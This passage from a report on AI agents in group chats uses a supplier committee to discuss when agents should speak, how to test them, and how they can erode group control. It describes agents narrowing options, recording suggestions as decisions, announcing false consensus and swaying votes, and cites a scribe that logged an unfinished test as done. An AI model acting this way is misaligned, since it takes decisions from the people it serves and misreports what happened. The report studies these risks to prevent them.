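The correct answers in a simulation may be artificial too. The *When2Speak* conversations were written to include one to three contributions from the agent, each with a clear trigger. A model trained on them learns when a scriptwriter thinks an AI should speak. There was no such trigger when Marek gave the wrong price, since Tom accepted it and drew the wrong conclusion.

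Sometimes a language model also scores the agent. Wang and colleagues point out that ProMediate, a 2025 framework for evaluating agents in negotiations among several parties, uses a language model to infer what timing people would prefer. A model can score far more discussions than people could read. But if the judge also treats relevance as a sufficient reason to speak, it will give a high score to an agent that speaks too early. An early version of GUIDE's judge caused a similar problem. Simulation works well for rejecting agents that obviously talk too much, but a good score doesn't show that people would welcome the agent's messages.

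### Why a 5% error rate can mean constant interruptions

Most turns in a group conversation don't need an agent, so even a small error rate produces many unwanted messages. Suppose the committee's discussion has 400 turns, of which 20 warrant a message from the agent. It speaks at 80% of those 20, a share known as recall, and wrongly speaks at 5% of the other 380. It therefore sends 16 wanted messages and 19 unwanted ones. Its precision, the share of its messages that people wanted, is

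16 / (16 + 19) ≈ 46%.

More than half of the agent's messages are interruptions, even though it stays silent at 95% of the turns where it should. Better recall would help little, since catching all 20 wanted moments would raise precision only to 20/39, or 51%. To reach 80% precision with 16 wanted messages, the agent can send only 4 unwanted ones across the 380 turns where it should stay silent, a false rate of about 1%.

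In general, if w is the share of turns that warrant a message, r is recall and f is the false rate,

precision = rw / (rw + f(1 − w)).

Precision falls as w falls, even if the agent's r and f stay the same. A company that tests its agent on transcripts full of errors will therefore measure a higher precision than the agent will have in ordinary use. PITCH is an extreme case, because somebody wanted almost every message in it.

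Overall accuracy is even less useful, because it ranks the agent in the example below one that never speaks. The silent agent is right at 380 of the 400 turns, or 95%, while the agent in the example is right at 377.

The comparison is fairer with the values from the section on when to speak, which are 10 points for a wanted message and −5 for an unwanted one. If every message has these values and Llama makes mistakes at the rates that Nama and colleagues measured, 400 turns would give the following results.

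| Agent | Wanted messages sent | Unwanted messages sent | Precision | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never speaks | 0 | 0 | None sent | 0 |
| 80% recall, 5% false rate | 16 | 19 | 46% | 65 |
| 80% recall, 1% false rate | 16 | 4 | 80% | 140 |
| Llama before training | 17 | 278 | 6% | −1,220 |
| Llama trained on examples | 10 | 17 | 37% | 15 |
| Llama after reinforcement learning | 16 | 86 | 16% | −270 |

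Reinforcement learning cut the missed turns from 52% to 19%, but the trained agent also spoke at 23% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. In a committee where only one turn in 20 needs a message, it would do worse than an agent that never spoke. These rates come from synthetic conversations and might change in real ones, but any agent that interrupts this often would have a similar result.

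The result also depends on the size of the group. An agent with 46% precision is still worth having in the committee, because the 16 useful messages outweigh the 19 unwanted ones. In a channel of 20 people, each unwanted message subtracts 20 points, so the same agent would score 160 − 380 = −220.

### A minimum test for the committee's agent

The company can run a useful test before the agent posts in the channel. The test requires past discussions from similar committees and help from the people who took part.

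1. *Replay the discussions live.* The software gives the agent one message at a time, with its real instructions and the documents that were available then. The agent never sees later messages. Because its outputs vary, the tester replays each discussion at least five times.
2. *Collect candidate messages.* These include everything the agent posted, the drafts it held back, and messages that the members themselves wish they had received. Without the members' messages, the test can't detect what the agent missed.
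3. *Ask the members.* Each of them marks an acceptable window for every message or says that it should not appear. The tester mixes the messages together and hides who wrote them, so that nobody marks the agent up or down for being an AI. Members answer before they see each other's choices.
4. *Fix the answer key in advance.* In a group of five, a message is welcome at any turn that falls within at least three members' windows. If there is no such turn, the agent should not have sent it. Corrections of figures on the published list follow a different rule, because members who prefer another supplier may not want them: they are due if the figure contradicts the document and nobody has fixed it within three turns, or straight away if someone is about to call a vote.
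5. *Count each need once.* If members wanted one correction at any of six turns, that is one opportunity for the agent, and a second copy of the correction is an unwanted message. The tester counts messages that were welcome, too early, too late or never wanted, and needs that the agent missed. Corrections, invitations and summaries get separate totals.
6. *Include cases where silence is right.* Some discussions should have errors that members corrected themselves, and some should need nothing from the agent at all.
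7. *Compare it with simple alternatives.* These are an agent that never speaks, one that replies only when somebody mentions it, and three messages at fixed times.

The test measures recall more precisely when it includes more wanted moments. If the agent catches 16 out of 20, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. If there is one wanted moment every 20 turns, a test needs about 2,000 turns to include 100 of them, which is close to the size of PITCH. A company with only a handful of old discussions can still identify an agent that replies to everything, but it can't tell 75% recall from 85%.

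The members should set the pass mark, since they will read the messages. If they would tolerate two unwanted messages for each useful one, the tester adds two points for each welcome message and subtracts one for each message that was early, late or never wanted. The agent passes if it scores above zero and beats all the simple alternatives. The tester should also read the worst discussion in full, because an agent can have a good total even if it interrupted one group after every comment. A replay can't show how people react to a message, so an agent that passes still needs checks in live use.

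## Leaving decisions with the participants

An agent can take a decision away from a group even if it has no vote. Suppose a committee's five members will vote on a supplier on Friday. If the agent had already cut the choice to two suppliers, written the only summary that one member reads, and told everyone on Thursday that the group agrees, the vote would do little more than approve the agent's work.

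### What it takes for people to decide

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, define human agency as a person's capacity to "willfully shape their future by taking action in their environment". That suits one person better than five, because Marek can lose the vote and the committee can still have made its own decision. For a group, it is easier to look at the procedure. The members decide if four conditions hold:

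- *Question and options*: members word the question, and any of them can add an option, such as splitting the order between two suppliers. They also choose the voting rule.
- *Rejection*: a member can ignore or dispute anything the agent posts without doing extra work or looking difficult in front of the others.
- *Understanding*: each member can say what the winning supplier will cost, what the company gives up by choosing it, and which facts are still uncertain.
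- *Confirmation*: the agent does nothing in the committee's name until the members have approved that specific step.

An agent's work can be easier or harder for participants to reject. If the agent's comparison table is the only one in the channel, a member who distrusts it has to rebuild it from three quotes, and most people won't. If each figure links to the right page of the quote, the member can check it in a few seconds instead.

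The role statement says that the agent won't commit the company to anything unless the committee confirms it, but it doesn't define confirmation. "I'll send Birch the order at five unless anyone objects" shouldn't count, because Tom reads the channel only at lunch and could miss it. The agent should name the supplier, the amount and the action, and wait for a yes from someone the committee has authorised to approve it. It should ask only about steps that bind the company or are hard to undo, because people who have to approve many trivial steps a day will probably start approving them without reading.

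### How control slips without a command

An agent can take over much of a decision without recommending anything, for example by how it frames the options. If a group is choosing a supplier and the agent asks "Arden or Birch?" when nobody has rejected Calder, it has removed an option. If it asks which supplier offers the lowest total cost, it has made price the main issue. The agent should repeat the question in the members' own words and list every option they haven't withdrawn.

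Speaking first can have a similar effect, because some members will read the agent's comparison before they have formed a view. The committee can guard against this by having each member privately record a first preference before the agent posts any comparison.

An agent can also take a decision away from the group in its written record, which is easier to overlook. Suppose Ruth writes, "Birch could work if they hold stock for us," and the agent records, "Agreed: Birch, subject to reserve stock." Anyone who prefers Arden then has to reopen a decision that nobody made. AI note-takers do make this kind of mistake. *One note in three*, a 2026 study of three AI medical scribes, describes a consultation in which the staff were still arranging a heart test, but the scribe recorded it as done.

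*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) includes a checklist for checking whether AI summaries turn suggestions and tentative plans into firm decisions. Under the guidelines in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), annotators mark a decision as unsupported if participants only suggested it in the meeting. A coverage audit would miss this error because the summary includes Ruth's point, but with the wrong status. The committee's record should therefore keep "proposed" separate from "decided", and the agent should move an item to "decided" only after members have voted on its exact wording.

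Finally, the agent can declare agreement too early. Suppose three members have said they like Birch, Joy hasn't posted, and Ines is still typing. If the agent writes, "It sounds like everyone is happy with Birch," Ines has to contradict an announced consensus if she disagrees. The agent should never infer agreement from silence or tone. It can count what members have said: "Three members favour Birch. Two haven't given a view."

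### Do people go along with an AI?

These risks would matter less if people discounted what a machine says. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, people heard a group unanimously give a wrong answer before giving their own, and many went along with it. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports that in versions with robots, people conformed significantly in one study but not in another.

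People may conform because they think others are probably right, or to avoid the social consequences of disagreeing. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls these informational and normative conformity, and reports that normative conformity is generally weaker with machines but can increase when a robot looks or acts more human.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, tried a version of Asch's experiment with moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Of the 165 participants, a control group answered without outside influence. Others joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same scripted answers without reasons, or heard answers from what they believed was an AI but was actually a set of recordings in a robotic voice. In one version the "AI" gave only its choice, and in another it added a sentence or two of ethical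 reasoning. On an index where lower scores mean more conformity, people scored 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons, and 1.56 with the AI that gave only its choice. The AI that gave reasons therefore influenced people about as much as the six actors did.

This isn't obviously bad, since somebody who changes their mind for a good reason is using their own judgment. But the AI's reasons were very brief, and they supported answers that the researchers had chosen for going against common moral views. We can't tell from the experiment which participants weighed the argument and which were just impressed that the AI gave one. Each participant also faced the AI alone, with nobody else to consult. The researchers work for a laboratory at Sberbank, a Russian bank.

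Several agents that agree with each other may be even more persuasive. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had each of 127 people chat with three GPT-4o agents. When all three agents argued against the participant on a factual question, opinions moved fastest and furthest, and confidence rose quickly. Opinions moved least when one agent disagreed with the participant and two agreed. On questions of value, the changes were smaller and less consistent. Some participants suspected that the agents were coordinating and held to their original view more firmly.

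Both experiments put one person among machines, whereas the committee has five people and one agent. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a mixed group in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*. Their software paired players at random for 40 rounds. In each round, both players described the same abstract shape, then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two were. When agents made up a third of the players, they supplied 60.7% of the words in the final shared vocabulary. When agents made up three quarters, the group's descriptions shifted from words like "rabbit" and "sit" to words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

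Players succeed in this game by copying a partner's words, so the game exaggerates how readily people would adopt an agent's terms in a real discussion. The experiment was also small. The condition with the fewest agents had only three, which implies 24 players in total. Still, an agent that writes every summary has many chances to spread its vocabulary. When Chen and colleagues told agents to stick to their own expressions, the groups agreed less, but the agents had more influence on the ideas in the final descriptions. The committee's agent should instead use the members' terms. If Tom calls Calder's pallets "awkward", the agent shouldn't change this to a "logistics compatibility risk".

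The company should also avoid adding a second or third agent that comments on the same choice. If the agents run on the same model and read the same documents, members could easily mistake the agents agreeing for independent support.

### The hidden-profile experiment

Córdova and colleagues set out to build an agent that helps groups decide better "without deciding for them". They put 414 people into groups of three, and each of the 138 groups had to choose one of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had a rating of average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as teaching and funding. All three members saw the ratings for four attributes, and each member also saw two that the others didn't. The instructions defined the right candidate as the one rated exceptional on the most attributes. Candidate A had four exceptional ratings, and B and C had three each. But the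 ratings each member could see pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to share them to find A.

The researchers randomly assigned 46 groups to each of three conditions: no agent, a private agent for each member, or one agent that wrote to the whole group. After at least five minutes of text chat, members voted individually. They knew they would earn a bonus only if all three members chose the right candidate.

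Every ten seconds, the agent's software checked for new messages. If there were any, GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful they would be at that moment.

| Intervention | What raised its score | What lowered its score |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Members discussed several things at once or asked what they had covered | The agent had summarised recently |
| Nudge to a quiet member | Somebody hadn't spoken in the last eight to ten lines | Everyone had contributed recently |
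| Devil's advocate | Everyone agreed quickly without objections | Members already disagreed |

If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote that message in under 75 words. The software then checked the chat again. If anyone had posted in the meantime, it discarded the message and started over.

Without an agent, 15 of the 46 groups unanimously chose A (32.6%). With each kind of agent, 26 of 46 did (56.5%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.022 for each kind), but with 46 groups per condition its size is uncertain. With the shared agent, members mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six privately held facts about A, compared with 1.7 without an agent. The private agents didn't significantly increase this number, but groups with private agents repeated widely known facts roughly half as often.

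These results are better than those of Alsobay and colleagues, whose agent posted at fixed intervals and drew out more facts without improving decisions. Córdova and colleagues suggest that their agent's design made the difference. Their task may also have been easier, because one member's own facts already favoured the right candidate, whereas in the city task everyone's facts favoured the same wrong option. The supplier committee's decision resembles the city task, because all five members start out preferring Birch.

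#### Agreement and accuracy

Groups with an agent also posted nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate, after allowing for how much each group talked. The agent could have helped people recognise the right answer, or made them more willing to agree on anything. The votes help distinguish between these explanations. The paper reports unanimity only as odds ratios, which imply the following numbers of groups.

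| Result | No agent | Private agents | Shared agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three chose A | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| All three chose the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Members split | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

The agent mainly increased how often groups agreed. When they did agree, they were right about two thirds of the time, with or without the agent.

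But most of the extra agreement was on the right candidate, A. The 92 groups with an agent produced 75 unanimous votes, compared with 46 if the result without an agent is doubled. Of the 29 extra votes, 22 were for A, or about 76%. If the agent had merely pushed undecided groups into picking any of the three candidates, only about a third would have been right. Some of the groups it brought together must have had good grounds for choosing A.

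The other seven extra unanimous votes were for the wrong candidate. With a split vote, those committees would at least have known that something was unresolved.

The experiment also counted every split group as wrong, even when two of the three members chose A and a majority vote would have picked the right candidate. The benefit for a committee like Ruth's could therefore be much smaller than 24 percentage points. The bonus gave members another reason to agree, because all three lost the money if one dissented.

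In 19 groups, A wasn't the clear leader for any member based on the facts they had seen. Six of the 11 such groups with an agent still unanimously chose A, compared with one of the eight without an agent. These numbers are tiny, and A may have been tied for first in some of these groups, but something other than shared facts may have influenced some votes.

#### How much the agent judged

Córdova and colleagues kept the candidates' ratings from the agent, so it couldn't have known the answer in advance. But its instructions included a summary template that listed how many exceptional ratings each candidate had, and that count determined the right answer. Once members had mentioned enough ratings, the summary nearly made the decision for them. That was fair in the experiment, because everyone had accepted the rule. In the committee, a table showing "Arden: 5 advantages, Birch: 3" would treat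 a low defect rate and convenient pallets as equally important, when the members should judge how much each one matters.

The shared agent also had a list of the attributes each member had private information about, though not the ratings. This would have helped it choose whom to nudge, but the committee's agent has no such list.

The devil's-advocate messages intervened most in the content of the discussion, because the agent chose which candidate to argue for. Its instructions were to state the current consensus, pick a rival candidate and give strong reasons for it. About three quarters of the people with a shared agent saw at least one of these messages. Under its role statement, the committee's agent couldn't post such a message, but it could ask every member for the strongest reason against the supplier they prefer. This would test a hasty consensus without making the agent an advocate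 for Arden, though nobody knows whether it would work as well. The experiment always used the three interventions together, so its results can't show how much of the improvement came from the devil's-advocate messages.

### Does an agent narrow the discussion?

An agent's messages can narrow a group's options well before a vote by drawing everyone towards the same few ideas. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, first tested this with simulations. They had GPT-5.2 agents continue 120 Reddit discussions and measured how similar the comments were in meaning, with a higher score indicating a narrower discussion. Human comments scored 0.225 and ordinary agents' comments scored 0.541. Giving the agents varied personas, based on real users' writing styles, reduced their score only to 0.458.

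The effect on people was different. The researchers placed 221 students in nine online threads about Thanksgiving memories. Three threads had only people, three also had ordinary agents and three also had agents with personas. After every two human comments, one of a thread's four agents had a chance to reply. Similarity among the students' own posts was 0.30 with ordinary agents and 0.31 with personas, compared with 0.40 without agents, so students covered a wider range of topics when agents were present. Of the students who posted, 63% got no reply in the human-only threads, compared with 27% in threads with ordinary agents and 21% in those with personas.

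This is encouraging, but it isn't good evidence that agents protect dissent. The similarity comparison uses three threads per condition, and the researchers don't report a significance test for it. An agent's questions could also make posts less alike without adding any new opinions. When one student wrote that the family dog had eaten the Thanksgiving meal, an agent asked whether there was enough left to salvage dinner, and an answer to that won't resemble anyone else's post. More importantly, the students were sharing their favourite Thanksgiving memories and didn't have to choose one as a group. An agent might lead the committee to discuss more topics but also make Marek less willing to hold out for Birch.

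### Testing for influence

To find out whether its agent sways decisions, a company needs to compare groups that have the agent with groups that don't, because it can't tell from one committee's vote how that committee would have voted without the agent. The groups could be employees re-enacting a decision from last year, as in the neutrality tests.

#### Private ballots

To test whether an agent sways a group's decision, each member privately records a preference and how confident they are in it, once before the agent posts anything about the options and again at the end. Nobody sees the first answers until after the vote, because announcing them would create the pressure to conform that the test is meant to measure. People also change their minds because of what colleagues say, so the tester needs some groups without an agent for comparison.

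A ballot partway through a test also helps, because ballots only at the start and end can't show when opinions changed. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) measured opinions before and after people reflected with an AI, and again after a group discussion. During the reflection stage, 13.8% of people in the AI group switched between supporting, neutral and opposing positions, compared with 6.4% in the control group. But during the discussion, the control group's opinions moved more, by 0.70 points on a seven-point scale compared with 0.55 in the AI group. The AI may therefore have made some changes happen earlier rather than causing additional ones.

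The researchers acknowledge that their result could come from useful reflection or from steering by the agent. The direction of the changes can help distinguish the two. If members move towards whichever supplier the agent described last, Arden or Birch, the agent is probably steering them.

#### Survival of dissent

The tester finds everyone whose first ballot was in the minority and counts how many still hold that view at the end. Suppose 40 of 80 keep their view in groups without an agent, but only 28 of 80 in groups with one. The agent may have worn dissenters down, or it may have brought out facts that rightly changed their minds. The tester should also check whether the dissenters' reasons appear in the final record and whether the people who switched can explain why.

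#### Reasons in members' own words

Before the final summary appears, each member privately writes why they chose a supplier and the strongest reason against it. Somebody who doesn't know which groups had an agent then checks these reasons against the documents and the discussion. A member who can't name any drawback of the winning supplier hasn't met the condition on understanding. A member who repeats the agent's phrase may still understand the choice, because people often pick up each other's wording. It is more worrying if several members give a reason that only the agent mentioned.

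#### Changing which option comes first

The cleanest test is to randomise something about the agent's messages that shouldn't matter, such as which supplier it names first. Suppose 120 groups choose between the same suppliers with the same facts. In 60 of them, the agent's comparison starts with Arden, and 36 groups choose Arden. In the other 60, it starts with Birch, and 27 choose Arden. The gap is 60% − 45% = 15 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance, is

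√(0.60 × 0.40 / 60 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 60) ≈ 0.09.

The 95% confidence interval is 0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.09, or from about −3 to 33 points. So the order could have had no effect, or it could have decided the outcome in a third of the groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 15 points, the tester would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15² ≈ 170

groups in each arm, or 340 in total. A company that makes 40 such decisions a year would need eight and a half years.

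Counting individual ballots instead of groups adds less information than the larger sample suggests, because members who have just talked to each other tend to vote alike. Sixty groups of five cast 300 ballots. If the correlation between ballots in the same group is 0.5, those 300 ballots carry about as much information as 300 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 100 independent ones. If every group votes unanimously, they carry no more information than 60 independent ballots.

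A small test that finds no gap is also weak evidence that there is none. With 60 groups per arm, the interval around a gap of zero would still run from about −18 to 18 points. Companies that use the same agent could pool their results, or its maker could run the test once for all of them. In the meantime, the company can reduce the risk by showing each member the three suppliers in a different order, so that any advantage from coming first is less likely to sway all five members toward the same supplier.

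### A benchmark for one user

Sturgeon and colleagues built HumanAgencyBench to test whether AI assistants support people's control over their own lives. Its 3,000 simulated queries cover six behaviours, such as correcting misinformation and asking clarifying questions. A language model grades most answers by starting at ten points and deducting for faults.

Of the six behaviours the benchmark tests, "Defer Important Decisions" is the closest to leaving decisions with people. A simulated user asks the assistant to make a major life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says they will act on the answer. The models consistently declined in early trials, so the researchers made the requests harder to refuse by adding arguments, such as that the user was under stress. Across all six behaviours, the 25 models tested gave people low to moderate support. Anthropic's models scored highest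 overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation. The researchers warn against treating the benchmark as a leaderboard.

Every query in the benchmark comes from one person, and behaviour that is right for one user becomes ambiguous in a group. If Ruth writes, "We're out of time. Just pick one," and the agent replies, "That's your decision, Ruth," it defers to her but takes the choice away from the other four committee members. It should return the question to the whole committee. In the benchmark's test of value manipulation, a user has an unusual priority, such as a liking for palindromes, and a good assistant respects it even if it costs the user money. In the committee, following one member's priority would impose it on everyone else.

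For most of these behaviours, the benchmark also relies on an explicit request that the assistant can refuse. But nobody asks the committee's agent to drop Calder from the list or to record a suggestion as a decision. A group version would need transcripts with situations where the agent could easily make mistakes like these. In one, a member would ask the agent to decide while others were still arguing. In another, the members would discuss a proposal and then change the subject, and the grader would check whether the agent recorded the proposal as settled.

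### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight, but only for high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

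An agent that helps choose a packaging supplier is unlikely to be high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, so an agent that ranks applicants for a hiring committee would probably qualify. The list also covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so a facilitating agent could become high-risk if the company used its participation counts in Joy's appraisal. Some narrow procedural and preparatory tasks are exempt, so a company in doubt needs legal advice.

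Under the 2024 text, most of these duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending law has since postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Even where it applies, Article 14 covers only part of what a group needs. It deals with whether people can understand, override and stop a system, which matches the conditions on understanding and rejection fairly well, but it doesn't require that the people affected set the options. For example, a hiring committee's agent could let an overseer stop it easily and still present only four of forty applicants, in an order that settles the choice.

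### What restraint costs

A serious objection to this approach is that it protects people's control but makes their decisions worse. The committee will have its supplier for three years. If the agent can tell that Arden is the better choice, Tom might well want it to just tell him.

The hidden-profile experiment supports part of this objection. Groups without an agent did worse, so complete silence can lead to worse decisions. But the agent in the other groups wasn't allowed to know the ratings or give its own verdict, apart from arguing for a rival when everyone agreed. No version of the agent openly recommended a candidate, so the experiment gives no evidence that withholding a recommendation makes decisions worse.

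The researchers had also defined a right answer in advance, but the committee's choice has none because the members disagree about what matters. Suppose the quotes show that 1% of Arden's boxes are defective and 3% of Birch's are, and that Arden costs 2,000 euros more a year. If nothing else separates them, Arden is better only if the company would pay more than 1,000 euros a year for each percentage-point drop in defects. The agent can post that last sentence. It gives the members almost everything useful in a recommendation and leaves them to judge what fewer defects are worth to the company, which is the one thing they can't get from the quotes.

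Restraint has a drawback when the members don't have time to work through such comparisons, or when they would make a mistake the agent could have pointed out. The rules already let the agent correct figures, and a committee could go further by voting to ask for a recommendation. One member's request shouldn't be enough, since that would let Marek or Ruth use the agent as an ally. Before the agent answers, the members should record private ballots and agree on how much each criterion counts, so they can see what the recommendation is based on and whose mind it changed.

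Córdova and colleagues suggest that groups may get used to an agent, even one that only facilitates, and gradually lose some of their ability to organise a discussion themselves. Their experiment brought strangers together once, for about eight minutes, so it couldn't detect this. A company could look for it by occasionally running a meeting without the agent and checking whether anyone still asks Joy what she thinks.

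## Writing the rules into a deployed agent and checking them in use

To put the committee's rules into effect, the company has to build them into a product. Products differ in which rules they can support and who can change them.

### What four products specify

#### ChatGPT group chats

In November 2025, OpenAI began a pilot in which up to 20 people could share a conversation with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) says the company taught the model to follow the conversation and decide when to respond and when to stay quiet. Members could mention ChatGPT to get a reply, and could write instructions for how it behaved in their group. OpenAI suggested using it to settle friendly debates as "an impartial referee" but didn't say what would make it impartial. The announcement includes no test of how well the model decided when to respond.

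Make Tech Easier reported that ChatGPT stayed out of greetings between friends but sometimes joined in uninvited, and that a setting could restrict it to replying when mentioned. ASCII.jp left automatic replies on and told ChatGPT to make cutting remarks. When somebody asked about the schedule for a new business, ChatGPT replied that starting right away was impossible, although nobody had said they wanted to. A setting that controls only when the agent speaks does not prevent this kind of mistake.

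According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, people could no longer create or join group chats from July 9, 2026, and existing ones would become read-only. OpenAI said it did this to simplify the product. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* had reported during the pilot that most users still preferred to talk to AI one-on-one, so the closure is weak evidence of whether the model interrupted too much. OpenAI also offers workspace agents that work in Slack. According to its release notes for business customers, the person who creates an agent chooses whether it answers relevant follow-up messages in a thread or replies only when mentioned.

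#### Claude Tag

Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, puts one Claude in a Slack channel, where everyone can give it tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes an optional "ambient" behaviour, in which Claude posts updates it thinks people need and follows up on tasks that have had no recent activity.

Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds* explains that Claude answers every direct message, follows every reply in a thread it has joined, and decides for itself whether to answer other messages in the channel. After the agent corrected Marek in a committee thread, it would therefore keep receiving the replies and might keep answering them. The company should instruct it to post the correction once and not post there again unless somebody asks it a question.

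At first, a small classifier looked at each message separately and decided whether Claude should act. In August 2026, Anthropic removed the classifier and let Claude decide using the rest of the channel, its memory and its standing instructions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026), Claude can then reply briefly, start longer work in a thread, pass the message to work already under way, or say nothing. Anthropic grades these choices against a rubric that includes how useful the comment is, how confident Claude is, and whether a person is better suited to respond.

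The announcement also claims that Claude became "roughly 30% better" at deciding when to respond unprompted. It doesn't give the measure, the starting level or the number of conversations, so the figure is hard to interpret. For example, the agent in the section on measuring interruption sent 16 wanted messages and 19 unwanted ones, and missed four chances to help. Cutting its unwanted messages by 30%, to about 13, would raise its precision from 46% to 55%. Cutting its missed chances by 30%, to about three, would raise precision only to 47% and leave the number of unwanted messages unchanged.

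Any member can turn off automatic replies or quieten a single thread. Members can also remove Claude from the channel unless a Slack administrator has restricted the command. According to Anthropic's guide to the settings, they can edit the channel's instructions too, unless an administrator has prevented it. In the committee, this would let Marek add an instruction to treat price as the main issue. The company should restrict editing of the instructions, then check that members can still turn off automatic replies.

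#### Facilitator in Microsoft Teams

Facilitator takes notes in meetings, tracks the agenda and answers questions put to it. Microsoft (2026) now plans to have it also search the web and post an answer in the meeting chat when a participant asks something factual and no one responds. That search couldn't answer a question from the committee about what Arden quoted. Jarvis, the speech agent described earlier, fills similar gaps from a document the participants chose.

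Microsoft has postponed this feature several times and now expects to start releasing it in February 2027. It says the agent typically gives these answers less than once per meeting, but doesn't explain how it measured this or say how many of the answers people welcomed. An agent that speaks this rarely could be missing most of the questions it should answer.

Someone with a premium Copilot licence has to turn on Facilitator for a meeting. Administrators can disable it for the whole organisation, and users can remove it from a meeting. Another switch controls all the AI features in a live meeting, but only organisers and presenters with licences can use it, according to itelio's *Microsoft Teams*, a copy of a Microsoft notice. Turning off these features also stops the notes, so a group that only wants fewer interruptions has to give up its minutes.

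Microsoft's FAQ says users can't customise Facilitator, so the committee couldn't give it the list of figures to check or a word limit. Facilitator also attributes its notes to a participant, which conflicts with the committee's rule that everything from the agent carries a label. Microsoft says it tested Facilitator on internal data and uses people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but the FAQ gives no results.

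#### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people connect to their own messaging accounts. On WhatsApp it uses its owner's account, so other members of a group may think the owner wrote its messages. Its rules are easy to inspect because they are in a text file that the owner can edit.

OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* tells the agent to respond in a group when somebody asks it something, when it can add clear value or when it can correct important misinformation. It should stay silent when people are chatting casually, when somebody has already answered or when a reply would interrupt. Marek's wrong price falls under both lists, because correcting it would fix important misinformation but interrupt Ines. The template doesn't say which list takes priority in a group. For the agent's scheduled checks on its owner's email and calendar, staying quiet takes priority unless something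 is urgent.

Under an earlier version of the template, the agent was not its owner's "voice" or "proxy" in groups. The current version lets the owner ask it to post on their behalf, so an update can change an agent's role as well as its etiquette. The template comes with no evidence that agents follow it.

These products' rules mostly cover when the agent speaks and which actions need approval. Apart from OpenAI's remark about a referee, they include no instruction to treat members or options equally, so the company will have to write those rules itself.

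### Instructions, code and settings

The company can write a rule into the agent's instructions, enforce it with code or leave it to a setting that members control. Instructions suit rules that require judgment, such as deciding whether two reasons are really the same, but a model may not follow them. Most facilitator agents in the simulated arguments described earlier seemed not to follow theirs.

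Code works well for rules that software can check without understanding the discussion, such as a limit on message length or a requirement that a vote has taken place. Preferences work well as settings, especially when one member's choice doesn't deprive the others of anything.

OpenClaw uses all of these to keep its agent quiet. The template provides the instructions. According to OpenClaw's *Groups*, the software also prevents the agent from replying in a group by default unless somebody on an approved list mentions it. The owner can change that setting for each group. For groups where the agent should listen to everything, OpenClaw recommends a mode in which the model's ordinary text stays private and the model can post only by calling a separate tool.

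That mode stops a stray "nothing to add" from appearing in the chat, but the software can't filter out messages that aren't worth sending, so a model that calls the tool too readily will still interrupt.

Some safeguards that look like code also depend on a model's judgment. In Claude Tag, a permission checker that runs on another Claude model reviews each action before Claude takes it. This provides a useful second opinion, but to make sure the committee's agent can't order boxes, the company should block its access to the ordering system until an authorised person has approved the order.

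### A specification for the committee's agent

The tables below turn the committee's rules into something a developer could build and a tester could check. The first covers messages the agent sends without being asked.

| Trigger | Permitted action | Exception | Who can override it | Enforced by | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A figure on the published list differs from the supplier's document by more than 2%, and nobody fixes it within three turns | One correction that names the document and asks for anything newer | Posts at once if somebody is about to call a vote | Any member, by pausing the agent | Instructions to find the claim, code to compare the numbers and count turns | Plant errors for and against each supplier, and have members fix half of them |
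| A document suggests that a supplier fails one of the company's published conditions | One notice in the channel | A pause doesn't stop it | The company, by changing the condition for every supplier | Instructions to spot it, code to limit it to one notice | Give each supplier an expired certificate in turn, with the agent paused and unpaused |
| It is noon on Wednesday | One request to all five members for facts the others may not know | Skips it if a member has already asked | Ruth, by changing the time | Code | Replay a discussion in which Tom has already asked |
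| A member is below the participation threshold at noon on Thursday | A private invitation that gives the reason and asks whether they want more room to speak | Leaves out anyone who has declined or is away | The member, by opting out | Code to count, instructions to word it | Swap names and ranks, and check that the same share of messages leads to the same invitation |
| It is Thursday morning | A draft summary in the pinned document | Waits until members have privately recorded a first preference | A majority, by cancelling it. Any member can add a missing reason | Instructions to write it, code to limit each reason to 25 words | Coverage audit |

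The second table covers requests, records and actions.

| Trigger | Permitted action | Exception | Who can override it | Enforced by | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A member asks a factual question in the channel | An answer with its source | Says so if the documents don't settle it | The member, by withdrawing the question | Instructions | Ask about facts that are missing from the quotes |
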